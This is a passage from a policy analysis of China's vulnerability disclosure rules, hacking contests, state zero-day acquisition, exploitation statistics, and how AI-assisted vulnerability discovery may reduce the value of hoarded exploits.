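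Two other cases come close. Benincasa reports that in 2018 APT40, a hacking group that works for the MSS, exploited a critical flaw a month before it became public, and that Qihoo 360 had discovered it. The flaw wasn't demonstrated publicly, and Benincasa doesn't say how Qihoo found it. Security companies sometimes discover flaws by observing attackers use them. If Qihoo did so here, the flaw passed from the hackers to Qihoo. The second case is the 2025 SharePoint attack, which followed a demonstration at Pwn2Own itself.

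### What the i-Soon files show

In February 2024 someone, perhaps an unhappy employee, published internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for Chinese government customers. Its contracts covered eight years and targets in at least 20 foreign governments and territories. A year later the United States made public an indictment of ten Chinese suspects in a case named after Wu Haibo, i-Soon's chief executive. *The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency* (Goto and Seto, 2025) discusses the case.

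In the leaked chats, Wu discusses whether i-Soon could get vulnerabilities from the Tianfu Cup. Insurance Journal (2025) describes an exchange about asking the police ministry for them. Benincasa infers from these messages that security agencies collect the contest's exploits and send them to their provincial branches, which forward them to contractors. Uren writes more cautiously that i-Soon's employees "believed" this was how it worked.

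Uren's wording is closer to what chat messages can support. The employees did business with provincial security agencies, so they were in a good position to know, and they were not writing for outsiders. But they could also have been repeating industry gossip. The published discussion of the chats does not trace a named exploit from the contest to i-Soon and then to a victim. Wu was also asking how to get contest exploits, which he would have had less reason to do if they had arrived routinely. And an exploit that went through a ministry and a provincial office might have reached a contractor only after the vendor had released a fix.

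The files are better evidence of how contests supply people. i-Soon created its own competition, the Anxun Cup, to attract skilled hackers, and was the main sponsor of another in 2023. Both were "capture the flag" contests. Players in such events solve prepared puzzles and do not have to reveal any zero-days, so most of what the state gains from them must be training and recruitment. Cary and Benincasa analysed more than 120 Chinese hacking contests held since 2004 in a study for the Atlantic Council.

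### A few very productive researchers

Benincasa tracked Chinese teams at the main hacking contests from 2013 to 2023 and examined the public credits for about 17,800 flaws reported to Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android. When he was unsure whether a report came from Chinese researchers, he counted it as not Chinese. By his count, Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of the flaws reported to the three programmes between 2017 and 2023.

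A few people did much of this work. Yuki Chen produced 68 percent of the reports to Microsoft from Qihoo's Vulcan team, then moved to a new company, Cyber Kunlun, and produced 62 percent of its reports. Qihoo's Android reports fell when Zinuo Han left, and the phone maker OPPO's rose when Han later joined it.

Several members of the Vulcan team did not leave until January 2021, after Qihoo's credits at Microsoft had begun to fall, but their departures help explain why those credits never recovered. Some of the missing reports later appeared under another company's name. Chinese researchers reported an average of 18 flaws a month to Microsoft from 2017 to 2020, and 22 a month from 2021 to 2023. Reports to Android held steady at 19 a month. These figures suggest that the 2021 rules did not stop Chinese researchers from reporting to foreign vendors, and they are better evidence of this than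 the earlier Atlantic Council data. They cannot show whether the MSS heard about the flaws first.

The MSS can reach these researchers through their employers. Qihoo, Cyber Kunlun, Tencent and Ant Group are in the top tier of the CNNVD's partner companies. More than half of the top-tier companies also help run or sponsor hacking contests. Qi An Xin, a co-organiser of the 2023 Tianfu Cup, earns over 40 percent of its main revenue from government and law-enforcement agencies, and Benincasa describes it as i-Soon's primary contractor, competitor and potential investor.

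Sponsoring a contest does not prove that a company sees the winning exploits. A company that employs the winner may not need that access, since it can submit the same flaw to the CNNVD to meet its quota. The researchers may not know how their findings are used afterward, and Benincasa found that there is usually no clear evidence linking them directly to state operations. One of the most famous, Qidan He, lost his job at the online retailer Pinduoduo after, by his account, refusing to do illegal work. Senior figures at other companies supported him publicly, but it is unclear whether they would also support someone who refused a request from the state.

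### Fewer Western targets, then less publicity

The organisers cancelled the 2022 Tianfu Cup because of the pandemic. When it returned in 2023, with $1.4 million in prizes, its targets had shifted towards Chinese products. Benincasa told Insurance Journal that Chinese contests now include domestic electric cars, phones and computers, and linked this to Beijing's effort to rely less on American technology. Finding flaws in those products makes them safer if the makers fix them. Uren points out that it also suits the security services, which will need ways into Chinese software as the people they watch switch to it.

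The Tianfu Cup did not take place in 2024 or 2025. In June 2024, a new contest in Qingdao, the Matrix Cup, offered about $2.5 million for exploits, including for Western products, and published little about the results. The Tianfu Cup returned on 29 and 30 January 2026. The police ministry now organises it, according to SecurityWeek's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*, which cites the research group Natto Thoughts. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports a prize pool of only RMB 1 million, about $140,000, for targets that included the iPhone 17, Windows 11, Chrome and Chinese phones. The contest's website blocked foreign visitors, and the organisers published no results.

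If the police ministry does run the contest, we can be much more confident that the state gets the exploits, because the organisers have to examine an entry to judge it. Outsiders would find it harder to learn what the ministry does with them than they did in 2018, when the winner and his target were public and Google could match the flaw to an attack.

### SharePoint and Microsoft's partners

Another possible source is the advance warning that Western vendors give security companies. Since 2008, Microsoft has told members of its Active Protections Program about flaws shortly before releasing the fixes, so that their products can block attacks from the day of release. Members have included many Chinese firms.

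In May 2025 a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel won $100,000 at Pwn2Own's Berlin event for breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July, but later said that attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws by 7 July. It named two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group based in China. The fixes were incomplete, and attackers got around them and broke into hundreds of organisations before Microsoft issued emergency updates later that month.

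Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Reuters that programme members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He suspected a leak, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating the possibility. In August Microsoft confirmed that it had stopped sending demonstration exploits to members in China and other countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would instead get a general written description when the fix came out.

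Microsoft confirmed the attacks, the Chinese groups' involvement and the new limits, but it did not confirm a leak or accuse a partner, and it declined to discuss its investigation's findings. The first attempts came suspiciously early, before attackers could have worked backwards from the fix. The attackers could have found the flaws independently, or learned of them as the details passed from Viettel through the contest to Microsoft. A leak from a partner seems at least as likely as any of these, partly because it had happened before. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

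### What depends on the 2021 rules

The two-day reporting duty, which Microsoft's new limits are meant to address, should not apply to a Chinese security company that learns of a SharePoint flaw from Microsoft, because the company is not SharePoint's vendor, just as Alibaba was not Log4j's. Such a company is more likely to come under pressure from its agreement with the CNNVD or a direct request by an agency, and neither depends on the 2021 rules.

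The contests don't depend on the disclosure rules. The halt to Chinese researchers' travel to foreign contests, the first Tianfu Cup and the attack on the Uyghurs all came more than two years before the rules took effect. The rules did give the travel halt a firmer legal basis, because Article 9's limits on sending undisclosed flaws abroad, read strictly, cover the organisers of Pwn2Own as well as foreign bounty platforms.

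The disclosure rules could matter more as the contests turn to Chinese products. If a contestant breaks into a Huawei phone and Huawei learns how, Huawei has two days to report the flaw to MIIT. A contestant who breaks into an iPhone at the same contest has no such duty, and whether the state gets the exploit depends on who runs the contest and who employs the winner.

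## Have the rules given China an advantage in zero-days?

Microsoft made the best-known claim that the rules have given China an advantage. In its *Digital Defense Report* of November 2022, it wrote that Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days over the previous year "likely reflects the first full year of China's vulnerability disclosure requirements", as SecurityWeek reported. It also wrote that the rules "might enable" parts of the government to stockpile reported flaws and turn them into weapons. Both statements are cautious, though SecurityWeek described them as a "direct connection" between the rules and the attacks.

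Microsoft cited a handful of attacks on software from SolarWinds and Zoho, on the workplace program Confluence and on its own Exchange Server. None of these products comes from a Chinese vendor, so the two-day reporting duty would not normally have brought their flaws to MIIT. A Chinese researcher could have voluntarily reported them to a state platform, but the hackers could also have found them on their own. A few examples also cannot show that Chinese groups used more zero-days than before, and SecurityWeek's account includes no count for the previous year. Microsoft acknowledged that known zero-days from all attackers were at a record high, so Chinese groups might have used more of them that year regardless of the law.

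The next edition, Microsoft (2023), covers July 2022 to June 2023. In its introduction, Microsoft vice president Tom Burt describes Chinese hackers as highly capable and names one group, Volt Typhoon, which planted malware in the networks of communications companies and other infrastructure in Guam and the United States. He stresses how well the group hid, which is a different skill from collecting zero-days.

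### The yearly counts

If the rules gave Chinese state hackers a large new supply of usable flaws, researchers should have seen them use more zero-days after September 2021. Google and Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, publish yearly counts of zero-days used in attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a fix was public, so its count would include a flaw that leaked from a mandatory report and was used while the vendor was still working on the fix.

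Vumetric's *Now Mandiant says 2021 was a record year* (2022) gives Mandiant's count for 2021, and Mandiant's own review gives the 2022 figure. The 2023 figure is from Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*. Google's review of 2024 attributed five zero-days to Chinese groups and five to North Korean groups. CyberInsider reported the 2025 count.

| Year | Zero-days attributed to Chinese espionage groups | Counted by |
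|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | Mandiant |
| 2022 | 7 | Mandiant |
| 2023 | 12 | Google |
| 2024 | 5 | Google |
| 2025 | at least 10 | Google |

There was no lasting jump in the annual count after the rules took effect. The count averaged 8.5 from 2022 to 2025, compared with eight in 2021, when the rules were in force for only the last four months. In 2022, the first full year under the rules, it fell by one.

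The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the ups and downs. If Chinese groups used an average of eight or nine detectable zero-days a year, counts between five and 12 would be unremarkable. A lasting doubling would probably be visible in the table, but an increase of a quarter or even a half could easily be hidden. These counts do not support the view that Chinese zero-days rose sharply after the rules. Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* reporter who investigated the trade in exploits, believes they did, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua.

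A longer baseline would help, because 2021 was an unusual year. Mandiant's *Zero Tolerance* (Sadowski, 2022) counted 80 zero-days from all attackers that year, more than double the previous record, set in 2019. If the Chinese count also jumped in 2021, most of that year came before the rules. China's lead over other countries is certainly older than the rules. Mandiant found that China had exploited more zero-days than any other nation from 2012 to 2021, as Security Affairs reported.

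### What the counts miss

The counts include only detected attacks, so they can rise when detection improves. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) recorded 58 zero-days that year, up from a previous maximum of 28. Google's researchers attributed the increase to better detection and disclosure, according to The Record's *Google, Mandiant say zero-day numbers reached all-time highs in 2021* (2022). An apparent rise in Chinese activity around that time could have the same cause.

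Analysts also cannot say who was behind many of the attacks. In 2025 they attributed 42 of the 90 known zero-days to a particular kind of attacker, including 15 to companies that sell spyware, SecurityWeek reported. In 2022 Mandiant and public sources attributed 13 to states, which was over 80 percent of the cases with a known motive, so at most about 16 cases had one. China's share of the cases that analysts could explain was more than 40 percent in 2022 and about a quarter in 2025, though the counting methods may differ. If analysts now identify more of the attackers, that alone should have raised the Chinese count. The lack of a clear jump in that count is then slightly stronger evidence that the rules did not have a large effect.

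The choice of targets makes the rules' effect harder to judge. Chinese groups have concentrated on security appliances and "edge devices", such as firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. These devices often lack the detection software that runs on ordinary computers, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, so investigators probably miss more of the attacks on them. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* also cites price lists from Nvwa, a Chinese programme that bought vulnerabilities, in which flaws in edge devices cost much less than exploits for the computers and phones that people use directly. The shift to these devices could therefore have let Chinese groups afford more zero-days while lowering the proportion that anyone detects, and neither effect depends on MIIT.

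Chinese hackers have other ways to find flaws. In a 2025 campaign that used malware called BRICKSTORM, they targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Google's analysts think the hackers could search any stolen code for new flaws. John Hultquist, their chief analyst, credits China's zero-days to an ecosystem of industry, academia and government, and the disclosure rules are at most one part of that.

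Finally, the counts include only flaws that were used. If the MSS were saving its best flaws for a war over Taiwan, they would not appear in the table. Microsoft's suggestion that the rules might enable stockpiling could therefore be true even though its explanation for the 2022 attacks looks weak.

### Fast attacks on published flaws

Some attacks cited as evidence of a zero-day advantage use flaws that are already public, known as *n-days*. Microsoft included these attacks in its 2022 report partly to show how quickly other hackers reuse a flaw after the vendor releases a fix.

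Chinese groups are very quick to exploit newly disclosed flaws. React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software for building websites, became public in December 2025, along with fixes. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reports that two Chinese groups were exploiting it within a day, according to the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike says the groups watch for new disclosures and prepare their tools in advance. Other attackers are also fast. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the break-ins that CrowdStrike saw through publicly disclosed flaws came within 48 hours of disclosure.

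Google has also seen more Chinese groups exploit flaws close to the date of disclosure, whereas Chinese hackers used to reserve zero-days for a few well-resourced groups, The Record reported. Google thinks they may have become faster at writing and sharing exploits. Early notice from a vendor's report to MIIT, or from a leak like the one suspected in the SharePoint case, could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know when the attackers first had the details, but the date of the first attack shows only that they had them by then.

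### How the United States gets its zero-days

China could have an advantage over the United States that the rules did not cause. DeSombre Bernsen's *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025), an Atlantic Council study, compares how the two governments acquire exploits. She interviewed security researchers, national security and intelligence officials, and senior people at companies that find flaws or build hacking tools in the "Five Eyes" countries, the United States and its four closest intelligence partners.

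She found that American agencies buy mainly through large contractors and insist on exploits that are extremely reliable and hard to detect. Such exploits are expensive, and middlemen add to the price. Smaller suppliers get work in what she calls "feast-or-famine" cycles. New graduates need another year or more of training before they can produce something a company can sell. The United States also relies heavily on researchers from abroad.

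In her account, China has a far larger domestic supply. Universities, conferences and hacking contests direct people to the security services and their contractors. Agencies sign shorter contracts with many companies, and they keep using an exploit as an n-day after the vendor has fixed the flaw. A Chinese agency can therefore get value from an exploit that an American agency would consider too risky or too old.

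The American half of the study is much stronger than the Chinese half. Uren (2025) points out in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* that the Chinese half reports what Americans think about China, without direct Chinese sources. Some of the study's interviewees also work for companies that would gain from the larger budgets it recommends. Still, the leaked i-Soon files independently support its description of a market with many small contractors. The study dates the start of China's effort to channel exploits to its security services to 2016, five years before the disclosure rules, and most of the advantages it describes would remain if China repealed the rules.

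The US government decides which flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board with members from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations against the danger to the product's users. The charter allows exceptions, including for agreements with outside partners, so some flaws the government buys may never get a full review.

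China has published no comparable procedure. American agencies mostly have to find or buy flaws, while Chinese law requires vendors to report them to MIIT. But the flaws reported to MIIT soon become less useful, whereas one that an agency finds or buys in secret can stay useful for years, so it is better suited to stockpiling.

### Does AI make a hoard worth less?

A stockpile of zero-days keeps its value only while nobody else finds the same flaws. Under the American idea of "nobody but us" (NOBUS), the National Security Agency could leave a flaw unfixed if it believed that only the United States knew about it and could exploit it. DeSombre Bernsen found that such confidence was already misplaced, because different researchers increasingly find the same flaws and governments "can almost never be sure" that theirs are unique.

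Chang Che, a writer for *The New Yorker*, argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2026 that AI removes the reason to hoard zero-days. According to Internetua's summary, he thinks China has copied the NOBUS strategy just as rivals have become able to rediscover secret flaws cheaply. Perlroth told him that a government has little reason to pay millions for an exploit if a model can find the flaw for a few hundred dollars. She thinks everyone now has to fix flaws as quickly as possible.

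His main example is a pair of critical flaws, which researchers call PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Calif, a Californian security company, found one of them with an OpenAI model. Another company, Wiz, separately found both, according to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026). PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October 2026. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, so somebody else had found or learned of a flaw before the announcement. A government that had been saving these flaws would no longer have been the only one to know about them once the companies found them.

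In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used its Claude model to search for vulnerabilities and found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this, a security service's private collection of zero-days gives it less of an advantage than it once did.

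Che adds that China is worse placed than the United States because it is slower to install fixes. Citing the internet-scanning company Censys, he says that a week after the PHP flaws became public, operators had fixed more than a quarter of vulnerable services in the United States but only 4 percent in China. EconoTimes gives almost the same percentages but credits them to another company, Bitsight. Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million machines that had been running vulnerable versions and found fixed versions on 26.2 percent of those in the United States, 3.8 percent in China and 33.5 percent worldwide.

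China's figure is very low, but the American one is also below the world average. Old software explains part of the difference between countries. Worldwide, operators had updated 68.6 percent of the machines on versions that PHP still supports, but only 6.4 percent of those on older versions. China's rate is lower than even the rate for older versions, so the age of the software probably isn't the whole explanation. The scans may also undercount fixes. Some suppliers add a fix to an old version without moving the customer to a new one, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* could miss such fixes because it goes by the version a server reports.

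These figures also don't show that the disclosure rules slow down repairs, because PHP is not a Chinese product and the delay was by people who run websites. Che's argument about incentives is better. Nine of the ten largest American technology companies pay outsiders who report flaws, compared with six of the ten largest in China. Apple and Google offer millions of dollars for the most serious flaws, while a leading programme at Tencent pays at most $15,000. A country that pays little for such reports will probably leave more flaws for attackers to find with AI.

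Attackers also benefited during the same week of patching, because nearly three quarters of the vulnerable American machines were still unfixed. The security company Dream alleges that a Chinese group used PHP2Shell together with a Linux flaw to break into servers affiliated with the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). If that is right, AI has not ended China's opportunities, because a group that moves quickly can do a great deal with publicly known flaws.

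AI could even make the mandatory reports more useful to the state. As models find more flaws in Chinese products, vendors will have to report more of them, and MIIT's collection will grow without any effort by the ministry. A model that can turn a description into a working exploit within hours would also make the few days before a fix more useful to an attacker. So AI may make the new reports that the rules supply more valuable, even as it reduces the value of flaws kept secret for years. But vendors can also use AI to write fixes faster, and the reports still come mainly from vendors in China, whose products matter less for spying on the US government.

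Chen Yixin, who heads the MSS, has discussed only the danger to China. In a September 2026 article, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and warned that some countries could now find many flaws quickly. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not mention his own ministry's hacking. His article is reasonable evidence that the MSS takes AI's effect on vulnerabilities seriously, but it does not show whether the ministry is holding on to flaws longer or using them sooner.

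A month later, two other Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban companies from exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. Customers abroad could still use such a tool over the internet. The proposal also exempts anything already released as open source.

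These exemptions would leave much of the capability available to everyone. The Chinese company Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 has been free to download since late August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The controls might keep some of the best unpublished Chinese tools in China, but they cannot stop foreigners from using GLM-5.3 to look for the flaws China has hoarded.
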